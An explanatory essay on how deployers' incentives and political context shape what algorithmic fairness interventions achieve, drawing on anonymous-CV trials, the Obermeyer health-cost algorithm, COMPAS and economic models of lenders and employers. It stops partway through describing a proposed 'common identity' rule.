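# How decision makers' incentives and political context shape what fairness interventions in algorithms achieve

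## What a fairness intervention is and who stands between it and its effect

Lenders, employers, courts, hospitals and welfare offices use algorithms to decide, or help decide, whom to approve, hire, release or treat. These systems use what an organisation knows about a person to predict something about them, such as whether they will repay a loan, and turn the prediction into a decision or a recommendation. Prediction of reoffending goes back to the 1920s and automated credit scoring to the middle of the last century, according to *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019), a workshop report from the Computing Community Consortium, a body of American computer scientists. The scale is newer. One screening rule can now run over thousands of CVs, so an error that was once limited to one recruiter's decisions can now affect hiring across the firm.

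A fairness intervention is a change to such a system, or to the rules on its use, meant to make the system treat groups more fairly. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system on people. The same intervention can help people under one deployer and hurt them under another. Some of the clearest evidence for this comes from removing names from job applications, an intervention that needs no algorithm.

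The Swedish city of Gothenburg tried anonymous job applications in two of its districts between 2004 and 2006. Applicants filled in a form that left out name, sex and country of origin, and managers chose whom to interview from the form alone. Åslund and Nordström Skans (2007), in *Do anonymous job application procedures level the playing field?*, compared 3,529 applicants for 109 positions in those two districts and in a third that recruited as usual. The anonymous procedure raised the interview chances of women and of people of non-Western origin. Women also got more job offers, but immigrants did not, possibly because the interview revealed their origin and cancelled the earlier gain. The city did not pick the districts at random, so these estimates depend on detailed controls for qualifications.

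A stronger experiment in France found the opposite. In 2009 and 2010 the state employment agency offered anonymous CVs to firms with more than fifty employees, 62% of which accepted, and researchers randomly chose which vacancies would use them. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) found that anonymous CVs made the firms less likely to interview and hire minority candidates. The gap in interview rates grew from 2.4 percentage points to about 13, according to J-PAL's *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes*, a summary by the research network behind the trial. The firms that volunteered had already tended to favour minority candidates. Their recruiters seem to have made allowances for gaps in a candidate's work history when the name and address suggested a minority background, which anonymous CVs concealed. Firms that had to take part might behave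 quite differently, so the result is not a reliable forecast for a compulsory scheme.

Staff in the personnel office of Gothenburg's comparison district had worried that anonymous forms would get in the way of their own work to recruit a more diverse workforce. IZA World of Labor's *Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination*, a review of trials in Europe, Canada and Australia, concludes more generally that hiding identity can reduce discrimination only where discrimination is high to begin with.

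In these two cases, how recruiters had been using the names seems to have mattered more than the design of the intervention. Researchers disagree about how far this applies to algorithms. Some emphasise technical design, while others emphasise the deployer's incentives, the organisation around the system, or political control over its purpose.

### Kinds of intervention

Anonymous applications are one way to hide a protected trait. Programmers do the same when they delete race or sex from a dataset, though a model with enough other data can often reconstruct what they deleted. Developers can also repair the training data, the past cases from which the model learns. Facial recognition performs worse on dark-skinned people partly because developers trained it on too few dark-skinned faces, as CCC notes, and they can fix this by collecting more.

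An intervention can also change what the system predicts. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial product that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care. The product predicted each patient's medical costs as a stand-in for sickness, but the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

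Other interventions constrain the decisions and leave the prediction unchanged. An employer might lower its cut-off score until every group's selection rate is at least four-fifths of the highest group's, since US employment guidelines treat a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact. Governments can also require audits or disclosure. *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a rule that requires a firm to show the regulator its training data and procedure. In the paper's model, a regulator with this access does best to let the firm use any characteristic that predicts the outcome, which is the opposite of hiding the trait.

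The last kind of intervention changes the process around the system. New York City has about 300,000 low-level cases a year, and missing a court date triggers an automatic arrest warrant. *A broader view of discrimination*, a textbook chapter by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, describes how researchers redesigned the confusing summons form and sent text reminders. The rate of missed appearances fell from 41% to 26%. In a risk score trained on the old records, much of that 41% would have counted as a trait of the defendants.

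### What the deployer wants and what the person wants

Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, set out the deployer's problem in a few symbols. For each person the deployer makes a decision W, which is 1 if favourable (hired, approved, released) and 0 if not. M is the person's merit, a word that means only the trait the deployer cares about, such as productivity or repayment. The cost of a favourable decision is c, for instance the wage. The deployer chooses W to maximise its objective,

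E[W · (M − c)],

where E stands for the average over everyone it considers. A person it refuses adds nothing, and a person it accepts adds their merit minus the cost. Since the deployer cannot see M in advance, it predicts M from the features it does see and accepts anyone whose predicted merit exceeds c.

The person subject to the decision cares about a different outcome, Y, which might be income for a job applicant or time in jail for a defendant. If Y₁ is the outcome after a favourable decision and Y₀ is the outcome after an unfavourable one, a favourable decision is worth Y₁ − Y₀ to that person. This quantity does not appear in the deployer's objective. If two applicants have the same predicted productivity, but one has another job offer and the other faces a year without work, the employer has no reason to distinguish between them. M and Y sometimes move together, as when a lender refuses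 a loan that would have ruined the borrower, but nothing in the setting guarantees it. Kasy and Abebe therefore consider, alongside fairness, how an algorithm affects inequality in outcomes and who gets to choose its objective.

A deployer can treat groups differently for several reasons. In preference-based discrimination, which economists call taste-based, the decision maker dislikes a group and is willing to give up profit to act on that dislike. For example, a lender who demands a higher predicted merit from that group turns away profitable customers. Competition from less prejudiced rivals reduces this kind of discrimination. In statistical discrimination, a lender who wants only to predict repayment lacks information about the individual and uses the group's average instead. Better information about individuals reduces this kind. Mismeasurement can also lead a deployer to treat groups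 differently, as in the health example.

A model trained on prejudiced decisions can favour the group that those decisions harmed. Rambachan and colleagues consider judges who release Black defendants only when they are unusually safe. The Black defendants in the release records then have lower risk than the White ones, so a model trained on those records will favour Black defendants.

### Three fairness metrics on one table

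A fairness metric is a number that compares how a system treats groups. For example, an imaginary lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups. The share who would repay, called the base rate, is 50% in group A and 20% in group B. The last column shows group B again after the lender raises its cut-off for that group.

| | Group A | Group B | Group B, higher cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay: approved / refused | 40 / 10 | 16 / 4 | 12 / 8 |
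| Would default: approved / refused | 10 / 40 | 16 / 64 | 3 / 77 |
| Share of all applicants approved | 50% | 32% | 15% |
| Share of repayers refused | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Share of defaulters approved | 20% | 20% | about 4% |
| Share of approved who repay | 80% | 50% | 80% |

Selection-rate parity holds when each group receives the favourable decision at the same rate. It fails in the first two columns, where the rates are 50% and 32%. Error-rate balance holds when people of equal merit face the same chance of a wrong decision in each group. It holds here because the lender refuses one repayer in five and approves one defaulter in five in both groups. Predictive parity holds when those selected from each group have the same average merit. It fails here because 80% of approved borrowers repay in group A and 50% in group B.

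To include the lender's motive, let M be 1 for someone who repays and 0 for someone who defaults, and let c be 0.6, so that a loan breaks even at a 60% chance of repayment. The lender earns 40 − 0.6 × 50 = 10 units from group A and 16 − 0.6 × 32 = −3.2 units, a loss, from group B. With the higher cut-off for group B, it earns 12 − 0.6 × 15 = 3 units from that group, and predictive parity now holds. The lender is better off and can point to a metric it meets, but it refuses creditworthy people in group B twice as often as in group A.

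Selection-rate parity would require a change in the opposite direction. Starting from the first two columns, the lender would have to either approve 50 people in group B, of whom at most 20 would repay, or refuse 18 more people in group A. The second option is levelling down, because it closes the gap by making one group worse off without helping the other.

The conflict between error-rate balance and predictive parity is a matter of arithmetic. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that in any group

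false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − r),

where p is the base rate, v the share of those selected who have the predicted trait, and r the share of people with the trait whom the system misses. If v is the same in two groups and p is not, the two error rates cannot both be the same, except in trivial cases such as perfect prediction.

Chouldechova's example was COMPAS, a score of how likely a defendant is to reoffend, where "selected" means flagged as high risk. ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to be labeled high risk. The score's maker, Northpointe, replied that it met predictive parity. Both claims were correct. In the data, from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended, so no score could have satisfied both sides.

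Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, drop the assumption that base rates are fixed. People respond to incentives, so an institution can adjust the size of a fine or reward for each group until the groups behave alike, and then both metrics can hold. But two people with the same classification may then face different consequences because of their group, which a court would be unlikely to accept for prison sentences.

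All three metrics compare W with M or with group membership, and none contains Y, so a deployer can meet one and still leave people worse off. Coots, Linn and colleagues examined seven prominent healthcare algorithms in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* and showed that popular fairness fixes can worsen outcomes for patients of every racial group.

### From objective to outcome

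Between an intervention and a person's life lie several steps, each with somebody in charge of it. The health algorithm shows them well.

Incentives first affect the choice of objective. The patients Obermeyer and colleagues studied were on risk-based contracts, under which a provider typically bears part of the cost of care and so has a financial reason to care about expensive patients as well as sick ones. Incentives then affect how the model is built. The developer has to choose a measurable target, and costs are already recorded in insurance claims, whereas a measure of health has to be assembled from diagnoses and laboratory results. A developer with a deadline will be inclined to use costs even if nobody who set the objective asked for them.

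A person then decides whether to act on the result. The health system automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment. It referred others above the 55th to their own doctors, giving the doctors background data on each patient and asking them to consider whether the programme would help. These doctors are the front-line decision makers, and they are busy and have their own opinions. CCC points out that unless such people follow the algorithm strictly, their decisions may not be fair even if its output is.

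A favourable decision does not guarantee a better outcome. Enrolment improves a patient's health only if the programme has enough nurses and appointment slots, which depends on whoever sets its budget. Immigrants in Gothenburg got interviews but received no more job offers than before. The people being judged also have incentives, as Penn and Patty's model assumes, and may change their behaviour once they know the rule.

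### Mistakes and conflicts of interest

Suppose someone shows a deployer that its system treats one group worse. If the gap is a mistake, closing it raises the deployer's objective, E[W · (M − c)], or at least does not lower it, so the deployer needs little more than this information and some technical help. If the gap serves the objective, closing it lowers the objective, and the deployer has a reason to resist or to do as little as it can to comply.

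The hypothetical lender has a conflict of interest because equal error rates lose it money on group B, and explanation won't change that. Statistical discrimination usually involves the same kind of conflict until someone supplies better information. Preference-based discrimination is harder to classify because a prejudiced loan officer reduces the bank's profit, so the gap is a mistake from the owners' perspective even though the officer intends it.

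Rambachan and colleagues split the gap between two groups' predicted scores into differences in base rates, in how well the data measure the trait of interest, and in the model's estimation error. Work on the algorithm can address only the measurement and estimation parts. The base-rate difference comes from the society that the data describe, and a deployer that profits from accurate prediction will want to keep using that difference.

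Real cases can be hard to classify, and Rambachan and colleagues give two readings of the health algorithm. In the first, the designers wanted to predict health, found no single measure of it, and used cost because it was convenient. In the second, cost was the right target for profit-maximising hospitals and insurers, and the wrong one only for society.

The manufacturer's response favours the innocent reading, at least of its own conduct. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the manufacturer confirmed the bias on national data covering more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a version that combined predicted cost with predicted health and cut the bias by 86% on one measure. But the manufacturer only sells the score. The hospitals and insurers that buy it pay for the care programme and collect any savings,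 so the manufacturer's willingness to fix the product is weak evidence about their willingness to do so.

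## The view that fairness can be built into the system

Researchers who put technical design first often cite the health algorithm because it was possible to find the fault, change one part and measure the improvement. For their wider argument, they compare software with the people whose judgement it replaces or informs.

### Why software is easier to examine than a person

A manager who rejects an applicant can give a reason that nobody can check, and may not know the real reason herself. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that this ambiguity often prevents the legal system from determining whether anyone has discriminated. An algorithm leaves less room for doubt because its builders had to decide what it would predict, which past cases it would learn from and how a score would become a decision. An investigator who obtains all this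 can change the sex on an application and run it again. She can also retrain the model without one variable and compare the results, whereas she cannot retrain a recruiter while holding everything else constant.

The same specificity makes trade-offs visible. An employer that wants its new hires to be both high-performing and more diverse can calculate how much performance it would give up for a given gain in diversity, and other people can then argue with its choice. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore regard algorithms as a threat to equity but also, with the right safeguards, as a potential force for it.

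The condition matters because most large commercial algorithms are proprietary. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that outside researchers can usually document a disparity but have to guess at its cause. The team could explain the bias in the health score because their records, unusually, included the inputs, the scores, the quantity the makers had chosen to predict and the patients' later outcomes.

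### Equity changes the cut-off and leaves the prediction alone

Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, showed that a decision maker who sincerely wants equity has no reason to alter the predictor by deleting race, dropping variables that correlate with it, or forcing the training procedure to satisfy a fairness metric. Many designers would start with these changes once an inspection has revealed a gap.

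They imagine a social planner, the economist's fictional decision maker who has society's interests at heart. She builds the algorithm, makes the decisions herself and has a fixed number of places to fill. She values the merit M of everyone she admits, but multiplies it by a weight ψ (psi) that can differ between groups. A weight above 1 for a disadvantaged group means that merit in that group counts for more. She cannot see M, so she relies on the best prediction of it from everything she knows about a person. Admitting that person then adds

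ψ × predicted M

to her total. To make the total as large as possible, she ranks everyone by this product and admits people from the top until the places run out. If the ranking stops at a value s, her rule is to admit a person when

predicted M > s / ψ.

The group with the larger weight faces the lower cut-off. The planner uses the weights only to set the cut-offs, so they give her no reason to predict M less accurately. Rambachan and colleagues call this result equity irrelevance because the planner's concern for equity doesn't change how she trains the predictor, though it strongly affects whom she admits.

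For example, an imaginary employer has five jobs and ten applicants.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted productivity of applicants | 90, 80, 70, 60, 50 | 75, 65, 55, 45, 35 |
| Hired with equal weights | 90, 80, 70 | 75, 65 |
| Hired with a weight of 1.3 on group B | 90, 80 | 75, 65, 55 |

The weight of 1.3 raises the score of the third applicant in group B from 55 to 71.5, just above that of the third applicant in group A. Total predicted productivity falls from 380 to 365, a loss the employer accepts to satisfy its preference.

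Suppose the employer also tampers with the predictor by deleting a test result that distinguishes the applicants in group B from one another, so that each of them receives the group's average of 55. The employer still hires two people from group A and three from group B, but it has to pick the three at random. Expected productivity drops to 335 with no gain in equity, and the strongest applicant in group B now has a two-in-five chance of rejection.

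More surprisingly, the result also holds when the data are biased. Employers rarely observe productivity, so they have to train their algorithms on a proxy such as performance reviews. If managers mark group B ten points too low, the planner trains on the reviews as they stand, adds ten points to the predictions for group B and then applies her weights. This requires her to know each applicant's group. She would discard the reviews only if she believed they carried no information about productivity.

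But the planner can't learn from the reviews that the error is ten points, because the data don't include true productivity, and Rambachan and colleagues take the planner's beliefs about the error as given. In a 2020 article reprinted for students in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus recommend causal models for this kind of problem. A causal model is a map of which factors influence which others. An analyst with a causal model of visa decisions, for instance, can ask whether the system would have granted a particular person a visa had that person belonged to another religion. If changing the person's religion never changes the decision, the system is counterfactually fair. Kusner and Loftus acknowledge that many different causal models can fit the same dataset, so the analyst also needs experiments and people who know the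 setting. Technical corrections for bias therefore require knowledge that the training data do not contain.

The planner's solution may also be illegal. Anti-discrimination rules commonly prohibit disparate treatment, which means directly using a protected trait to treat individuals differently. In the example, the employer accepts a score of 55 from one group and refuses 70 from the other.

### Changing the label in the health algorithm

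Rambachan and colleagues assume that everyone agrees on which trait counts as merit, and they mention the health algorithm as a case where people disagreed. The problem in that case was the label, the quantity that developers train a model to predict.

Obermeyer and colleagues examined scores that predicted the cost of care for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The score's developers had excluded race from the inputs. The score was fair by one common test, since Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same ($5,147 and $4,995 respectively at the median score). But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate prediction of cost understated how ill they were. They had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, though they used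 emergency departments and dialysis more. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and worse control of diabetes than White patients with the same score, by margins that imply death rates 7.6% and 30% higher respectively.

The researchers then trained three new predictors on the same records, changing only the label. One predicted total costs, another avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. For each predictor, they looked at the patients in the top 3% of scores, whom the hospital would enrol automatically. The first three columns below give this group's share of all costs or conditions.

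| Label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the Black share of the group, while the predictors differed much less in how well they predicted costs or illness. None of them brought that share near 46.5%, the figure the researchers calculated by simulating a world without the disparity. In the simulation, they repeatedly replaced White patients above the enrolment line with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill.

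Doctors' discretion achieved much less. Of the patients the hospital enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with the same scores would have produced 18.3%, and selecting the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have produced 26.9%. Defenders of technical design see this comparison as strong support for their view, because the doctors knew their patients and still corrected only a small part of the error.

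In the manufacturer's national data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The new label, which combined health with cost, reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. These figures come from stored records and do not show how many more Black patients a hospital enrolled or whether anyone's health improved.

The researchers and the manufacturer planned to include the improvements in a future round of development, but regulators did not wait for that. On 25 October 2019, a day after the study came out, New York's financial and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth Group's chief executive and asked the company to prove that the algorithm was not racially biased or stop using it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*. The study had not named the product, but Fox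 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* identified it as Impact Pro, and Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* named the vendor as Optum, a UnitedHealth subsidiary.

Obermeyer and colleagues had hoped other manufacturers would copy the fix. Obermeyer later co-wrote *The Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, which advises health organisations to list their algorithms, screen them for bias and scrap any they cannot repair. When it was released, Medical Device Network quoted him as saying that such algorithms were very widely used, so one well-publicised repair had evidently not been enough to change the industry.

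### Why the fix suited the vendor

The vendor could adopt the new label without changing its patient records, inputs or training process, and the researchers helped without pay. Because the label still included cost, the vendor could keep selling the product to buyers who wanted to control spending. New York's letter may have added pressure later, but it cannot have prompted the vendor's initial cooperation, since the study had already reported the trial of the new label.

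Hospitals and insurers had less to lose from changing the label than the word "cost" suggests. Obermeyer and colleagues note that care programmes of this kind save money by preventing the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, but increase spending on primary care and help at home. Avoidable costs are therefore the relevant measure for a buyer who wants savings. On that measure, the predictor of chronic conditions does almost as well as the predictor of total costs (18.2% against 18.7%), and the predictor of avoidable costs beats both while raising the Black share to 21.0%. On these figures, choosing total costs as the label was partly a mistake about what the buyers wanted. The hospital could also keep enrolling the top 3%, so a new label would change who received places but not how many there were. Those who lost places would be healthier patients, mostly White.

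A buyer whose income depended on finding the patients with the highest total costs would lose by switching to predicting chronic conditions, because the share of costs captured would fall by about a quarter, from 16.5% to 12.1%. The hypothetical lender in the previous section is in an even worse position. It already predicts repayment, which is what it profits from, so it has no better label to find.

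### Which kind of fairness to build in

Illness was an obvious alternative to cost for the health programme, but people disagree about what a fair competition in hiring or admissions should reward. In *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*, Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2021) look to political philosophy for a way to choose, and their version of technical design depends heavily on context.

Formal equality of opportunity means that the best-qualified candidate wins and that irrelevant traits play no part. Designers usually implement this by making the system ignore traits such as race or sex. Arif Khan and colleagues add that the test must be equally accurate for every group. In their example, the SAT, an American college entrance test, overstates the potential of students who can afford a lot of preparation and understates the potential of those who cannot. The cost-based health score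 would fail this standard too, even though it ignores race.

This kind of equality ignores how people got their qualifications. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a society that lets every child compete to become a warrior, although only the children of warriors get enough food and training to win. The winners then gain further advantages. If a bank gives female employees smaller portfolios and slower promotions, they will later lose senior posts to men who are by then better qualified, and eventually the difference in qualifications seems to fully explain why men get those posts. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson calls this discrimination laundering.

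Substantive equality of opportunity aims to give people a real chance to build qualifications. Some versions try to separate the effects of effort and luck on a person's record, and to reward only effort. Arif Khan and colleagues doubt that anyone can do this, because effort and luck can reinforce each other. For example, a talented child in a circus family practises hard, the family responds with more coaching, and the child then practises harder. They also doubt that deployers would want to make this separation, because a bank needs customers who will repay, not customers who would have repaid in better circumstances. The economist John Roemer avoids the separation by ranking candidates only against others from similar circumstances. His method identifies the best candidates in each group but doesn't provide a way to choose between candidates from different groups.

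Arif Khan and colleagues instead treat substantive equality as a question about who will get the chance to develop in the future. They place it and formal equality at opposite ends of a spectrum. A king who wants to know whether anyone in his kingdom can outrun him needs only a formally fair race. Loan decisions also lie near the formal end. A software company could move closer to the substantive end by setting a basic coding test, drawing lots for interviews among those who pass, and training the people it hires. College admissions lie closer still to the substantive end. Where a society shuts a group out of nearly every desirable position, a purely substantive approach may be necessary. On this account, the mathematical conflict between fairness metrics is a conflict between values, and the system's designer has to decide which value matters more in that setting.

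An employer pays the full cost of training the people it hires, while a college shares the cost with students, who pay fees and spend their time. Arif Khan and colleagues argue that this sharing gives the college a strong incentive to admit students for their promise. Suppose that training a promising candidate costs 20 units more than training a better-prepared one, and that both institutions value a more varied intake equally, at 15 units. The employer would pay all 20 units, which is more than 15, so it picks the better-prepared candidate. The college would pay only 10, with the student covering the other 10, so it picks the promising one.

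This part of their argument relies on examples, without data on how employers or colleges behave, and probably overstates the contrast between them. An employer can recover some of its costs by paying less during training. A poor student may be unable to pay the college's other 10 units, in which case the arrangement that makes the college generous excludes the people it was meant to help. The general point holds up better. A training subsidy may do more than a change to the ranking software to get employers to choose on promise. Arif Khan and colleagues conclude that a fairness intervention has to take account of the decision maker's incentives and the surrounding politics.

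### Deployers who do not share the aim

The technical case is strongest when the person in charge wants the fairer result, as Rambachan and colleagues assume their planner does. The method works just as well for a prejudiced employer. In the hiring example, such an employer can take the same accurate predictor, put a weight of 0.75 on group B and give four of the five jobs to group A, and an auditor would find nothing wrong with the predictor.

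Some technical researchers accept that better design is sometimes the wrong remedy. Kusner and Loftus give two warning signs: a trait such as ethnic origin influences nearly every piece of information in the causal map, or earlier attempts to remove a bias failed because people changed their behaviour to get around them. In such cases, they argue, an algorithmic solution would hide the problems of a system that needs fundamental change. They doubt that making predictive policing more accurate would resolve the ethical objections to it.

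Defenders of technical design reply that a clear constraint can bind even a deployer who dislikes it. New York City forbids employers to use applicants' credit histories in hiring, and ban-the-box laws keep criminal records out of the first stage. A legislature can write rules like these into the specification of a hiring system, where an inspector can check for them. Rambachan and colleagues extend the argument to private firms. In their model, a regulator can neutralise a firm's prejudice if it sees the data, the training procedure and the decision rule, but not if it sees only the decision rule.

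The letter to UnitedHealth illustrates the reply, because the regulators could name a product and a defect and put the burden of proof on the company. They called the results unlawful "whether intentional or not", so they did not have to prove intent. A regulator who suspected thousands of individual doctors of the same bias would have had no single product or company to act against.

But a fairness constraint applies only to the quantity it is defined on. New York's regulators objected that the algorithm underestimated the health needs of Black patients. If they had checked only whether the score predicted its intended target with equal accuracy for both groups, the original product would have passed.

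## The view that deployers meet a fairness rule in the way that costs them least

A fairness rule leaves a deployer free to change anything the rule does not mention. Economists and political scientists who start from the deployer's incentives base their argument on this freedom. Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2024), in *Regulating Algorithms*, describe a regulation as a set of permitted ways of deciding, from which the firm chooses the most profitable. Whether the people affected are better off depends on that choice.

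### The cheapest way to equalise approval rates

An imaginary lender has 1,000 applicants in each of two groups. It approves everyone it expects to profit from, which is 600 people in group A and 400 in group B. A new law then requires equal approval rates for the two groups. The lender can comply by approving fewer people in A, more in B, or both.

In A, the lender first refuses its least profitable borrowers, so the first refusal forgoes $0.50, the second $1.00 and the k-th 0.5k dollars. In B, it first approves the people who narrowly missed approval, and the k-th extra loan loses k dollars. Refusing x people in A therefore costs about 0.25x² dollars, and approving y more people in B costs about 0.5y² dollars.

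The lender needs x + y = 200 at the lowest total cost. The cost is lowest when the last refusal in A costs as much as the last approval in B. Otherwise, the lender could save money by doing more of the cheaper one and less of the other. So 0.5x = y, which makes x about 133 and y about 67.

| Response | Refused in A | Added in B | Approval rate in A and B | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only add approvals in B | 0 | 200 | 60% | $20,000 |
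| Only refuse people in A | 200 | 0 | 40% | $10,000 |
| Cheapest way to reach parity | 133 | 67 | 46.7% | $6,667 |
| Cheapest way without fewer approvals in total | 100 | 100 | 50% | $7,500 |

Under the cheapest response, about 67 fewer people get loans than before the law. A clause forbidding the lender from reducing its total approvals would prevent this at an added cost of $833. The lender might then save money in another way, such as by making the extra loans smaller or charging more for them.

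Only the second row of the table shows levelling down in the strict sense, because group B gains nothing there. The cheapest response is a partial form of levelling down, since 67 people in B gain a loan while 133 in A lose one. The lender would level down strictly if even the first extra loan in B lost more than $100, because the 200th refusal in A costs the lender only $100 in profit.

A looser rule costs much less. If group B's approval rate had to reach only four-fifths of group A's, the lender would refuse about 56 people in A and approve about 35 more in B, at a cost of roughly $1,400. These figures exclude the loan's effect on the borrower, who may be worse off after a default than after a refusal.

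### How a lower standard can discourage people from qualifying

The lender example treats each applicant's merit as fixed. In practice people decide whether to train, save or keep up their payments partly according to what they expect to get for it. Penn and Patty describe this decision with two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of qualified people who receive the favourable decision, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unqualified people who receive it. Let r be what the favourable decision is worth to a person. Someone who qualifies at a cost of c can expect r · TPR − c, and someone who does not bother can expect r · FPR. Qualifying is therefore worthwhile only for people whose cost is no higher than

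r · (TPR − FPR).

Suppose a job is worth 10 units, and an employer hires 80% of qualified applicants and 30% of unqualified ones. The cutoff is 10 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 5. If the employer lowers its standard and hires 90% of qualified applicants and 60% of unqualified ones, everyone's chances improve, but the cutoff drops to 3 because the lower standard helps unqualified applicants more.

If the cost of qualifying is spread evenly from 0 to 10, the share of applicants who qualify falls from 50% to 30%, and the share of new hires who are qualified falls from 73% to 39%. If nobody had changed their behaviour, the share of qualified new hires would have fallen only to 60%.

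Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, showed that this effect can defeat a hiring quota even when two groups start out identical. In their model, employers see each worker's group and an imperfect test score, and give the better job to anyone who scores above a standard s. If F_q(s) and F_u(s) are the shares of qualified and unqualified workers who score below s, the incentive to qualify is

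w · [F_u(s) − F_q(s)],

where w is the value of the better job. This is Penn and Patty's cutoff in other symbols. When the standard is so low that everyone passes, both shares are 0. When it is so high that nobody passes, both are 1. Either way there is no point in qualifying, so the incentive is strongest somewhere in between. Lowering a very high standard strengthens it, and lowering one that is already fairly low weakens it.

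An example with a test that people can pass, fail or get an unclear result on shows how a quota can go wrong. Qualified people pass 30% of the time and get an unclear result 70% of the time. Unqualified people get an unclear result 20% of the time and fail 80% of the time. The job is again worth 10 units, and in both groups the cost of qualifying is spread evenly from 0 to 10 units. The employer loses twice as much on an unqualified hire as it gains on a qualified one, so it hires only people who are at least two-thirds likely to be qualified.

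| | Group A | Group B before the quota | Group B under the quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the employer hires | Pass, unclear | Pass | Pass, unclear, three-quarters of fails |
| TPR | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| FPR | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| Cutoff | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Share who qualify | 80% | 30% | 20% |
| Share hired | 84% | 9% | 84% |

Before the quota, the employer believes that most people in A are qualified and most people in B are not. It therefore estimates that someone with an unclear result has a 93% chance of being qualified if they are in A and a 60% chance if they are in B, so it hires such people from A and rejects those from B. Few people in B bother to qualify under such a strict standard, which makes the employer's low opinion of them correct.

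The quota requires equal hiring rates. If group B makes up a tenth of the applicants, the employer's cheapest response is to keep hiring from A as before and hire people in B who failed the test. People in B learn that they will probably get the job even if they are unqualified, so fewer of them qualify, and the employer has to hire still more people who failed. The share of B who are qualified eventually settles at 20%, down from 30%. The employer meets the quota but now has grounds for an even lower opinion of the group.

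### When the result fails

Coate and Loury called their results mixed. The employer in the example could also meet the quota by applying A's standard to B. This would lower the standard for B but raise B's cutoff from 3 to 8, and in time 80% of both groups would qualify. Either outcome is possible under the quota, and the employer's initial beliefs help determine which one occurs. Coate and Loury also found that a quota always removes the stereotype if a higher standard always means fewer hires, even after workers have responded to it, because the employer can then equalize hiring rates only by using equal standards.

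The argument also holds only if people know roughly how the deployer will judge them and can act on that knowledge. Penn and Patty point out that this assumption fits tax compliance or eligibility for benefits, but not a past criminal record or a medical diagnosis.

Laboratory evidence gives some reason to doubt the pessimistic case. In *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*, Carlin, Kidd and Pot (2007) had people play out the model. The experiment easily reproduced the good outcome, in which the quota works. Where theory predicted the bad outcome, players invested in qualifying more than predicted. The researchers attributed this to a certainty effect, the extra weight people give to a sure result.

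### Equal error rates and equal incentives

The quota in the example is a form of selection-rate parity. Error-rate balance would have ruled out the bad outcome because it requires the same TPR and FPR in both groups. The two groups then have the same cutoff if the job is worth the same to each. Patty and Penn (2023), in *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, connect error-rate balance with the economic idea of envy-freeness. When error-rate balance holds and people's preferences do not depend on their group, nobody awaiting a decision would rather belong to the other group.

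But a deployer can also meet error-rate balance by levelling down. Suppose a test gives rates of 0.9 and 0.1 in group A and, because the data are worse, 0.7 and 0.3 in group B. Better data on B would cost money. The deployer could instead replace half of its decisions in A with coin tosses, which brings A's rates to 0.7 and 0.3. This lowers A's cutoff from 8 to 4 and does nothing for B. Penn and Patty use this kind of randomisation as a step in a proof and say they do not recommend it as policy.

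Equal cutoffs still produce unequal groups if qualifying is harder for one group. Penn and Patty work out when an institution can get both groups to comply at the same rate while giving them the same reward for the same decision. If qualifying is harder for group B at every level of cost, the institution can't do this and has to offer B a larger reward.

In another example, 50% of one group and 16% of the other would comply without any incentive, but the first group also contains more people with very high costs of complying. A large enough common reward brings both groups to 84%. In a third example, the groups start at 50% and 84%, and a common reward can equalise them only if it is negative, which means the institution would have to penalise compliance until only 16% of each group complied.

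### Making the employer use one standard

*Interventions Against Machine-Assisted Statistical Discrimination* (Zhu, 2025) proposes a rule called common identity, which acts on the employer's beliefs. A regulator can inspect these beliefs when they are scores from a machine-learning model. Under the rule, the employer calculates the score each applicant would get as a member of group A and as a member of group B, averages the two with fixed weights, and applies one cut-off to the result.

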